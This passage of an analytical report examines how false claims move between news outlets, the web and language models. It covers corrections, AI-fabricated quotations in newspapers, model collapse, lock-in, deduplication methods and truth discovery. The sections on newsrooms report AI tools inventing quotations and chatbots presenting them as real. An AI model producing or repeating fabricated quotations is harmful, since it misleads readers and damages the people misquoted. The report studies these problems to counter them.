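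These scores are probably near the best case. The BBC is easy to find online, and in a smaller test without answer options the leading chatbots scored 11% to 13% lower. The study also graded answers against the BBC's same-day report. If the BBC had later corrected a figure, a chatbot that repeated the original error would still have counted as right, so the test is weak evidence of how chatbots handle corrections.

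Still, its main finding applies to them. If a search for the factory fire returns the agency's corrected page, a good chatbot will probably answer "two". If it returns three of the newspapers that never changed their reports, the chatbot has no better evidence than a model trained on those reports. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeated copies in a prompt can outweigh a more official source. Gracia's labelled test suggests that a chatbot would usually give the corrected figure if the search put a correction notice in the prompt.

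A user's question can also contain the error. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some of their questions so that each assumed something false. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who read the first report of the fire but missed the correction might ask why the fire that killed twelve people spread so fast. A chatbot could find an accurate article about the cause and never mention that the death toll was wrong.

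Academic search assistants have a similar weakness. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes giving eight assistants the title of a well-known retracted paper about scientific mentoring, rephrased as a question. They retrieved and summarised the study. He also raises the case of a user who uploads a retracted paper as a PDF. A copy downloaded before the retraction carries no notice, and a chatbot asked only to summarise it may not search for one.

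## Whether machine-written text feeds errors back into the corpus

A chatbot's mistake can end up in a newspaper if a reporter copies it, and a later model may then learn it from the newspaper. This is circular sourcing with a language model as one of the sources. One full turn of the loop has five steps:

1. A model produces a false claim, such as a quotation from someone who never said it.
2. A publication prints the claim.
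3. Other sites republish the story, and an encyclopedia may cite one of them.
4. A crawler saves these pages, and a developer trains a new model on them.
5. The new model repeats the claim to other writers.

Journalists have documented the first two steps many times, and the third, republication, at least occasionally. The fourth step can only be inferred for any particular claim, because developers of frontier models don't publish their corpora. The fifth is plausible, since Alber's team showed that false articles in a corpus can change a model's answers. But nobody seems to have followed a single false claim through all five steps.

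### A quotation that Nina Jankowicz never gave

In July 2025 the Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper, published a story about a fake video of Barack Obama's arrest that Donald Trump had posted. The story quoted Nina Jankowicz, an American disinformation expert, who supposedly called the video "political disinformation at its worst". *Why this Indian newsroom AI story scandal should terrify readers* (Dawes, 2025) reports that Jankowicz wrote on the social network Bluesky that she had never spoken to the paper. She then saw the quotation on MSN, Microsoft's news site, and in the answers of AI tools, which presented it as real.

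The evidence for the last step is Jankowicz's own account, and Dawes doesn't name the AI tools or reproduce their answers. He infers from the story's style and its anonymous "global desk" byline that a language model wrote the quotation. That is probably right, but his account includes no confirmation from the newspaper. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* retells the story and adds, without giving a source, that search engines and aggregators spread the quotation.

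Dawes published his article on 8 August 2025, within weeks of the original story, so the chatbots almost certainly found the quotation by searching the web. The case therefore shows a shorter loop, in which a false claim goes from a model to a newspaper and back to a chatbot without any model being trained on it. Neither account mentions an encyclopedia that cited the quotation, and there is no public evidence that a later model learned it.

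The Economic Times removed the quotation without printing a correction. Dawes describes another of its stories from that month, about a fake apology attributed to the chief executive of the company Astronomer. The paper added a fact-check deep inside some versions and left others unchanged, so even copies on the publisher's own site disagreed.

Press Gazette tracks newsroom cases in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). In one, The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the views of the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as a quotation from him. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column credited to an invented author, and grew suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. What's New in Publishing reports that Ars Technica retracted an article after its editors found that an AI tool had made up quotations from a named source. According to the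 Columbia Journalism Review, 15 of 53 newsletter posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a journalism fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, contained fabricated quotations.

It is often unclear whether a model was involved in a published error. The digital rights group EFF found that a technology site had published a bogus quotation attributed to an EFF staff member, and that the journalist had used it again in two later stories. EFF left open whether the cause was AI or human carelessness.

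Misquotations probably dominate these lists because the person misquoted can complain. Jankowicz found hers because she monitors mentions of her name. Nobody is watching for a wrong rainfall figure, so known cases are a poor guide to which errors are most common.

### How much news and web text AI writes

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 9.1% of the articles as at least partly AI-generated and 5.2% as entirely AI-generated.

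False alarms can't explain much of that figure. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new, a rate of 0.1%. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but an independent test found a similar rate. In a sample, a second detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its AI labels. Some of the disagreement arises because the two detectors classify articles that mix human and AI writing differently.

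Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of articles, compared with 9.3% for smaller newspapers. This slightly strengthens the case for favouring established publishers. But developers can't rely on newspapers to label AI-written text. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

Russell and colleagues also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. The samples are small, and the two groups may cover different subjects, but the gap is too large to be chance. Human-written articles may still contain most of the invented claims, because there are far more human-written articles. If those rates held for the whole collection, wholly AI-generated articles with an invented claim would make up about 2.1% of all articles,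 and human-written articles with one would make up 4.5%.

Three studies have measured the wider web:

- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran Pangram on English pages that were new to the Internet Archive.
- Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran Open Pangram, a free version of the detector, on English pages of all ages from Common Crawl.
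- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used Open Pangram on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, with a second detector for the English ones. They estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human text from crawls made before 2022, and how often they miss AI text from labelled examples, then corrected the totals.

| Study | Pages | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
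|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 32.8% |

The second and fourth rows are hard to reconcile, because both studies used the same archive and detector only a month apart. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and their correction can raise the estimate to account for AI text that the detector missed. Those choices may explain part of the difference, but it is too large to treat either figure as settled. Bestvater and colleagues did find signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, which is close to Dolezal's figure. However, only 10%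 to 15% of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these are not a random subset.

The studies all found much less AI text on official pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for .gov sites and 6.1% for .edu sites, compared with 29.5% for .com. They also found less on the sites that other important sites link to most. A corpus weighted towards such sites would therefore contain less AI text than the raw crawl.

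AI-written text isn't necessarily false, since many people use a chatbot only to tidy their prose. Dolezal and colleagues checked 33 monthly samples for incorrect statements and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of errors (a correlation of −0.19). With so few months, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also found that AI pages were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity score 33% higher than other pages.

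### What happens when models learn from models

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models, a process called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

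A simple example shows why rare content goes first. Suppose that one of 100 documents about the factory fire mentions a locked exit, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. It then writes 100 new documents, each with a 1% chance of mentioning the exit, and these replace the old ones as the next model's corpus. The chance that none of them mentions it is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, no later model can learn about the locked exit. The chance of losing it within five rounds is nearly three-quarters. Real models also introduce errors, which their successors can learn.

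This kind of sampling does not depend on whether a claim is true. On average, a claim's share of the documents stays the same from one round to the next, but chance moves it up or down until every document makes the same claim. The probability that a claim ends up in every document equals its starting share. If 90% of the documents give the wrong death toll of twelve and 10% give the right one of two, there is a 90% chance that all of them will eventually give the wrong toll.

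Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the outcome changes if developers add new text to the old instead of replacing it. They proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows with every round when new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error when data accumulates. Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern.

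The fire example works in a similar way. By the time the corpus has grown to $k$ times its original size, the latest batch is only $1/k$ of it, so chance has less and less influence. If a claim starts with share $p$ and each batch has $n$ documents, the variance of its eventual share is at most

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{4^2}+\dots\right) \approx 0.645\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

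With batches of 100, "two" would stay at around 10%, give or take 2.4 percentage points. Accumulation keeps the correct figure from disappearing, but it also preserves the wrong figure's majority.

Text on the web accumulates more than it is replaced, because many old pages stay online and old crawls stay in the archive. A developer who trained mainly on recent text would move closer to replacement. Dolezal and colleagues also note that it is still unknown whether models deteriorate in the same way when they learn from a mixture of different models' output instead of their own.

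Neither result shows whether a particular false claim will spread, because people don't republish model output at random. Let $R$ be the average number of new published copies that each existing copy leads to through chatbots and their users. If $R$ is 0.5, forty copies lead to twenty more, then ten, and the total never passes eighty. If $R$ is above 1, the number keeps growing until a correction or a lack of interest stops it. A striking quotation presumably has a higher $R$ than a dull one, and a well-known debunking should lower $R$. No one seems to have measured $R$ for a real claim.

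It also matters whether models make the same mistake each time, because Krestnikov's experiments suggest that models learn scattered errors much less readily than consistent ones. Invented quotations mostly differ from story to story. A popular misconception that many chatbots repeat in the same form is therefore more likely to complete the full loop than Jankowicz's quotation, unless many sites copied the quotation.

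### Knowledge collapse

People may also learn a narrower range of things from chatbots and then write the texts that train the next models. Andrew Peterson calls this knowledge collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, and argues that relying on a few models gives a few institutions the power to decide what knowledge spreads.

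In Peterson's model, people can learn about a subject either through full research, which can turn up anything, or through a cheaper AI system that returns only fairly common knowledge. Their combined findings form the public's picture of the subject. When the AI cost 20% less than research, that picture ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there was no discount. People could still choose research if they thought rare knowledge was worth the cost, which limited the damage.

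The size of the effect depends on assumptions about the discount and how much the AI leaves out. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of another knowledge-collapse model, which concerns AI agents. That model's result depends on how much less effort people make once AI is available, which its paper didn't measure. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption that is getting harder to defend.

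People may also notice when an AI's answer fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that a population need not become better off when it gains people who copy, which is easier than learning for themselves, because copying depends on other people's research. Access to an AI system did not remove the paradox, but letting people learn for themselves after a copied answer failed did. This remedy works only if errors have visible consequences. A farmer will notice bad planting advice, but few readers would discover that a fire reported to have killed twelve people actually killed two.

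*RAG Collapse* (2026) concerns a faster version of the problem, in which a model retrieves documents it wrote and its answers collapse. It also gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, although the choice of films came from the model. Estimates of AI text on the web therefore miss some claims that came from models.

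*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) tested whether model output is in fact narrowing. The researchers collected answers on 155 topics, some of them specific to 12 countries, split each answer into separate claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then measured the diversity of the claims, a calculation that ecologists also use for species:

$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

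Here $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. Four equally common groups give a diversity of 4. If one group has 97% of the claims and the other three have 1% each, the diversity is about 1.2.

Diversity generally increased over time, which counts against steady collapse. But Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that frontier models often reduced a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. Both findings can be right, because output can become more varied and still be narrow. Diversity also isn't a measure of accuracy, since a chatbot that gave a different false death toll every time would score higher on diversity than one that always gave the correct toll.

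### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop can make people confident of something false. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI system each estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. Each person then treats the announcement as new evidence, unaware that it already includes their own opinion.

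Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means full trust, and 0 means none. Confidence that passes from the people to the AI and back comes home multiplied by

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echoes grow faster than the supply of new measurements, and the group settles on a wrong value with growing confidence. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

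The theorem implies that the group will be wrong but doesn't specify by how much. Because the AI averages 100 people's separate measurements, the final error should usually be much smaller than one person's error in a single measurement. Averaging would not reduce the error if everyone had started with the same mistaken news report. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out fact-checking and other ways an AI system or its users might get independent information.

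They next ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people and an authority that summarised their views. On each of four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the topics were matters of opinion, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the results are weak evidence of how real readers would treat a false fact.

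The researchers' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked for a sudden change in the trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could test.

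When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The new versions may also have attracted different uses, or differed in ways unrelated to learning from users. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and propose randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run. Even a clear loss of variety would not show that users had come to believe anything false, because WildChat records what people wrote to a chatbot, not whether it was true.

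## Removing copies and counting independent sources

A copied error can do more damage than an isolated one because a model learns from every copy. Some remedies reduce how much the copies count. Developers already do this to some extent when they remove duplicate pages, though usually to save computing time and to stop models from reproducing their training text verbatim. Database researchers have gone further and tried to work out which sources copied from which, so that forty copies of a news agency's report count as little more than one.

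### How software finds a copied page

The simplest method for finding copies uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a number. Identical pages always produce the same number, so software can compare the numbers instead of the texts. But adding a single comma changes the number, so this method misses a news agency story that a newspaper has republished under its own introduction.

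To find near-duplicates, developers usually compare overlapping runs of words. The phrase "the fire killed twelve people in" contains two runs of five words, "the fire killed twelve people" and "fire killed twelve people in". If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in two pages, the similarity of the pages is

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the number of runs the pages share, divided by the number that appear in either page. Comparing every pair in a corpus of billions of pages would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how it worked for FineWeb:

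1. Software applies a hash function to every five-word run on a page and keeps the smallest number.
2. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions and divides the 112 results into 14 groups of eight.
3. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
4. Pages that match a common third page join the same cluster, and the software keeps one page from each cluster at random.

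For any one hash function, two pages have the same smallest number with probability $s$, because every run is equally likely to produce it and the pages agree only if they share that run. The chance that the software matches them is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

This is 92% for pages with a similarity of 0.8 and 56% at 0.7, but only about 5% at 0.5.

### One agency report in forty newspapers

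Suppose the agency's report on the factory fire has 400 words, and so 396 overlapping five-word runs. Of the 40 newspapers, 25 print it almost word for word (five with no changes), ten cut it to half its length, and five rewrite it.

Changing one word in the middle of the report breaks five runs and creates five new ones. The two versions share 391 of their 401 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.98, so MinHash is practically certain to match them. A version that stops after 200 words has 196 of the original 396 runs, a similarity of 0.49, so MinHash will probably not match it to the original.

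A reporter who rewrites the story in 300 words might copy only a twelve-word quotation from the fire chief. That leaves eight shared five-word runs and a similarity of about 0.01. Both stories report the same death toll, but MinHash has almost no chance of matching them.

Some developers also delete any passage of 50 tokens or more that occurs elsewhere in the corpus. This catches shortened stories, because their remaining paragraphs all appear in the full version.

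| Method | 25 almost verbatim | 10 cut to half | 5 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole page | Removes 4 | Removes none | Removes none |
| MinHash, with FineWeb's settings | Removes 24 | Removes up to 9 | Removes none |
| Deleting repeated passages | Deletes most repeated text | Deletes most repeated text | Deletes only long quotations |

The ten shortened stories may match one another even if they don't match the original. If all ten papers dropped the same final paragraphs, MinHash would reduce them to one page, but if they kept different paragraphs, most would remain. Altogether, MinHash would probably leave between 7 and 16 apparently separate reports of one phone call to the fire brigade.

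Removing copies can also remove a correction. If four of the 25 papers with near-verbatim text changed "twelve" to "two", their pages would still count as copies of the others. Keeping one page at random would then delete all four corrections 84% of the time, leaving only "twelve".

Substantially updated articles can differ enough from earlier versions to escape this kind of matching. *CulturaX* (2023), a corpus in 167 languages, therefore also removed pages that shared a web address. The rule, as described in the paper, does not favour the latest version.

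### How well software recognises reprinted news

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) measures how many reprints these methods miss, using old American newspapers, which took more than half their content from news agencies and syndicates. Trained annotators went through every front-page article from hundreds of papers on four days between 1930 and 1974 and grouped those that came from the same original. Agency stories go out of date quickly, so the annotators could find nearly all the reprints of a story by checking papers from around the same day.

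The reprints had few word sequences in common. Two copies were 23% similar on average when the researchers compared five-word runs, and 19% of the pairs shared no run of ten words. Much of the difference came from software that had misread the scanned pages, so copies on today's web should be easier to match.

The researchers also trained a neural network to turn each article into a list of numbers, so that reprints of the same story get similar lists. They scored each method's groupings on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the annotators and 0 means no better than chance. The neural network scored 91.5 and hashing scored 73.7. A slower version, which used a second network to directly compare the pairs most likely to be reprints, scored 93.7.

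They then applied both methods to about 13 million news articles from C4. The network placed 902,019 articles in clusters of duplicates, and hashing placed 81,994. In a sample of 50 clusters that only the network had found, 20% were wrong, compared with 44% for clusters that only hashing had found. One of the network's clusters contained three differently worded articles about a comic shop's Star Wars day in Horsham, England, so the network can catch at least some rewritten stories.

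But a network that detects rewritten stories can also mistake separate reports for copies. When Silcock and colleagues examined 50 pairs that the network had wrongly matched in the old newspapers, 48 were different articles about the same story. Seven involved the same two reports of a house fire in Frederick, Colorado. Both reports gave the death toll as seven, but one described the youngest victim as a few months old and the other as 13 months old. They also differed on whether a neighbouring miner had shouted to wake the family or climbed in through a window. These differences suggest that two people had gathered the facts separately, which makes their agreement stronger evidence for the death toll. Deleting one report as a duplicate would lose that evidence.

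A developer can avoid this loss by labelling reprints instead of deleting them. *Southern Newswires* (2025), a collection of mid-century news agency stories, gives all versions of a story a shared identification number. Every local version stays in the collection, and researchers can see which ones are the same story.

### What removing duplicates does to models

Early studies found large benefits from deduplication. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on deduplicated text recited memorised passages a tenth as often, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Silcock and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which passages that occurred ten times in the corpus appeared in models' output about a thousand times as often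 as passages that occurred once. These findings concern exact wording, so they don't show that a model trained on deduplicated text is less likely to repeat a copied claim in other words.

Later experiments found that removing more duplicates isn't always better. FineWeb combines 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and its makers began by removing duplicates across all of them. This deleted as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of the remaining text scored little better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in.

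To find out why, the researchers trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it. The removed text, once deduplicated within that snapshot, produced the better model. The kept text contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages often stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, which probably explains why the method deleted so many of them from older snapshots.

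The researchers then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results. They also tried several lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page for each web address, but all of them made the models worse. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing small clusters, which would include a news report with forty copies, can do harm.

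Under FineWeb's approach, an article can enter the corpus once for every snapshot in which it appears. An uncorrected report that stays online for ten years may therefore count many times, while one that the publisher deletes after a week may count once or not at all.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the DCLM corpus, also reports that many duplicates remained after processing without apparent harm. It suggests that duplicates are damaging only in large numbers, or that aggressive removal also deletes many good pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), however, found that a less thorough version of MinHash made models worse. The results are compatible if thorough removal helps within one crawl but deletes too much when applied across many.

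Results also differ between languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) compared models trained on text from before and after deduplication in a range of languages. Deduplication generally improved performance, but by amounts that varied widely and had no clear relationship to how much text a language had.

All these comparisons used general measures of performance, which barely reflect whether a model gets individual facts right, so they are poor evidence about whether deduplication reduces copied errors.

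### Removing copies while repeating favoured sources

Developers often remove copies from a corpus and then add repetition back. For GPT-3, OpenAI used MinHash to remove near-duplicates from Common Crawl. But it showed the model the sources it considered high quality more often than their natural share, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). *FineWeb2* describes "rehydration", a step that repeats documents based on how many duplicates they had. Rehydration helped even in languages where deduplication had made little difference.

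Repetition isn't necessarily harmful. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that small models trained on only 100 million unique tokens did best after 59 passes through the data, whether or not the researchers had first deduplicated the text more thoroughly. But repeating only selected sources changes the proportions of true and false claims, which repeating the whole corpus does not.

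Suppose deduplication leaves one agency report that gives a fire's death toll as twelve and one local report that gives it as two. If the developer then includes each agency report four times and each local report once, "twelve" again outnumbers "two" by four to one. This may be reasonable if agencies are usually more accurate, but the extra copies add no evidence about this fire. Deduplication and repetition both change how often a claim appears without regard to how many people went to the scene.

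### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Database researchers faced a similar problem when they combined data from websites that contradicted each other. The field that tries to find the right answer among such sources is called truth discovery. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines as examples of errors that spread from source to source.

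*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed using shared mistakes to detect copying between sources. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the right answer without copying, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a source gets a fact wrong by itself, $n$ the number of possible wrong answers, and $c$ the chance that a copier copies any particular fact instead of finding it independently. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is

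$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n} \text{ if they are independent, and } c\,\varepsilon + (1-c)\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n} \text{ if one copies the other.}$$

With an error rate of 0.2, 100 possible wrong answers and a copying rate of 0.8, the probability that two sources make the same mistake is 0.0004 if they are independent and about 0.16 if one copied from the other. A shared mistake is therefore 400 times as likely if one source copied. A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely, so it is very weak evidence of copying.

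In the paper's example, five sources state where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 and added some errors of their own.

| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
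| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple majority vote gives the wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy because sources 3, 4 and 5 outvote the others. The method of Dong and colleagues starts with no information about which answers are true, so its first round can use only how much the sources agree. It estimates a 99% chance of copying among sources 3, 4 and 5, and an 87% chance between sources 1 and 2, which agree about three scientists.

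It then reduces the votes of likely copies. The first source to support an answer gets one full vote. Each later source gets a vote equal to the chance that it did not copy from any of the sources already counted:

$$I(S) = \prod_{S'} \bigl(1 - c\,P(S \sim S')\bigr)$$

Here $P(S \sim S')$ is the estimated chance of copying between source $S$ and an earlier source $S'$. With $c = 0.8$, the three sources that place Halevy at Washington get about 1, 0.2 and 0.04 votes, or 1.24 in total. The two that place him at Google get about 1 and 0.3, or 1.3 in total.

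| Answer | Simple votes | Votes after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Halevy: Google (correct) | 2 | 1.30 |
| Halevy: Washington | 3 | 1.24 |
| Carey: UC Irvine (correct) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Carey: AT&T | 1 | 1.00 |
| Carey: BEA | 3 | 1.24 |

DeWitt's correct employer wins for the same reason as Halevy's, so the method now gets four of the five right. In the next round, it uses these answers to check for copying again. Sources 1 and 2 share only answers that the method now treats as true, so the estimated chance that one copied the other falls to 18%. The votes for Google then rise to 1.85.

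The researchers added an estimate of each source's accuracy to correct the answer for Carey's employer too. Every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8. After each round, its accuracy becomes the average probability that its answers are true. A source with accuracy $A$ then votes with weight $\ln\bigl(nA/(1-A)\bigr)$, and the method again reduces this weight for copying. Source 1 gains weight because it was right about the other employers, and by the fourth round its answer for Carey outscores BEA. By the eleventh round, source 1 has an estimated accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.40 for source 3.

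### What the method got right, and how to fool it

The researchers also tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting got 71 right. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79, discounting copies raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87.

The shops that others copied most were not especially reliable. A simple vote among the ten shops that seemed to have the most copiers was right for only 58% of the books.

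In simulations where most sources were copiers, estimating sources' accuracy without checking for copying did worse than simple voting. Copied mistakes won the early votes, which made the copiers look accurate and gave them more weight in later rounds. This is a serious problem for judging publishers' reliability by how often they agree with the rest of a corpus.

The researchers also tested their method against groups of dishonest sources. Even 1,000 sources that copied everything from one another could not change the method's answer on a single fact against 25 ordinary sources. But six were enough when each copied only half its other answers and chose the rest at random. Four were enough when one was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of their other answers from it, choosing the rest at random. A propaganda network whose sites also published different material might therefore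 be better at fooling the method than one that posted the same articles on hundreds of sites. Changing the answers on many facts at once was usually harder.

### Google's estimate for 119 million pages

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied truth discovery to the web. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple three-part statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. Their method then alternated between estimating which statements were true and estimating how accurate each page was.

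The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did. In an illustrative example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan, but the programs misread some pages and extract each answer 12 times. The researchers therefore estimated each program's reliability separately, so that a page wouldn't be rated less reliable because a program had misread it.

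"Knowledge-Based Trust" estimates an accuracy score for about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. This is good evidence that software can separate accuracy from popularity, at least for facts that can be written as a subject, an attribute and a value.

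But the system treated sources as independent. With its starting values, each correctly extracted vote multiplies an answer's odds by 40. If thirty-six newspapers printed "twelve" and four correctly printed "two", the odds would favor "twelve" by $40^{32}$ to 1, and the system would rate the four accurate papers as less reliable. The researchers noted that methods for detecting copying existed, but that using them on billions of sources remained an open problem.

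### Applying truth discovery to a training corpus

A developer doing this for a training corpus would first have to extract claims from ordinary prose. Modern language models are probably much better at this than the programs of 2015, but running one over trillions of tokens would be expensive. The software would also have to recognise when two articles describe the same fire, and that reports of two deaths and then three can both be correct when published if the toll has risen. The 2009 method covered only facts that rarely change, such as who wrote a book.

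Detecting copying takes extra computation because it involves comparing pairs of sources. The 877 bookshops formed about 385,000 pairs. The 26 million websites in Google's data would form about 340 trillion. Software could skip most of these, since few pairs of sites discuss enough of the same facts to compare. Among the bookshops, only 2,916 pairs shared at least ten books.

FineWeb's published pipeline has no step that extracts claims or estimates who copied whom. *VERA* (Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2016) found that none of the many truth-discovery methods suited every kind of claim on the open web.

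Sources can share a mistake without copying, because some mistakes are much more common than others. If two people independently write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the basic method would treat their agreement as strong evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues proposed a version that gives less weight to common mistakes. It needs a reasonable estimate of how common each mistake is, and copying can distort that estimate.

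A well-established truth can also come from a single origin. An electoral commission counts the votes, and every newspaper copies its figures. Discounting the copies is correct, but it leaves only one source, so the result depends on how much weight the method gives the commission. Suppose the commission is right 99% of the time, and two independent blogs that are each right half the time agree on a different figure. With 100 equally likely wrong answers, the formula gives the commission's figure odds of 9,900 and the blogs' figure odds of 10,000, so the blogs' figure narrowly wins. That would be sensible if the blogs had counted the votes themselves, since they would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but not if both had misread the same early tally.

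Estimating copying between articles is more practical than estimating it between whole publishers. Silcock and colleagues processed 10 million articles on one graphics processor in under 12 hours. A developer could use their network to find reprints, label them as in *Southern Newswires*, and sample the whole group about as often as one or two separate reports. This would reduce the weight of a copied death toll without deleting any local version. To calculate the group's weight with the effective-number formula, the developer would need to estimate how strongly the papers' errors are correlated. The network would also have to get better at separating reprints from independent reports of the same event, since confusing the two accounted for nearly all the false matches in the researchers' sample.

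## Attaching source, date and correction records

Removing copies changes how much each report counts, but the remaining text still doesn't show who published it, when, or whether the publisher later withdrew it. A developer could instead keep all forty reports of the factory fire and attach this information to each one, including the newspaper's name, the date, and a record that the agency changed "twelve" to "two" the next day.

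### How training with source labels works

A source label is text, such as a domain name, that identifies where a passage came from. Most developers discard this information before training. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models then have little except writing style to tell sources apart by. They suggest that training with labels could teach models to judge sources better, although the models trained this way so far have been small.

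Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used a simple method:

1. For the first 90% of training, software puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document.
2. The model reads the label, but the training loss covers only the document.
3. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model also works on questions without one.

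During the labelled part, the loss for a document is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid u, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

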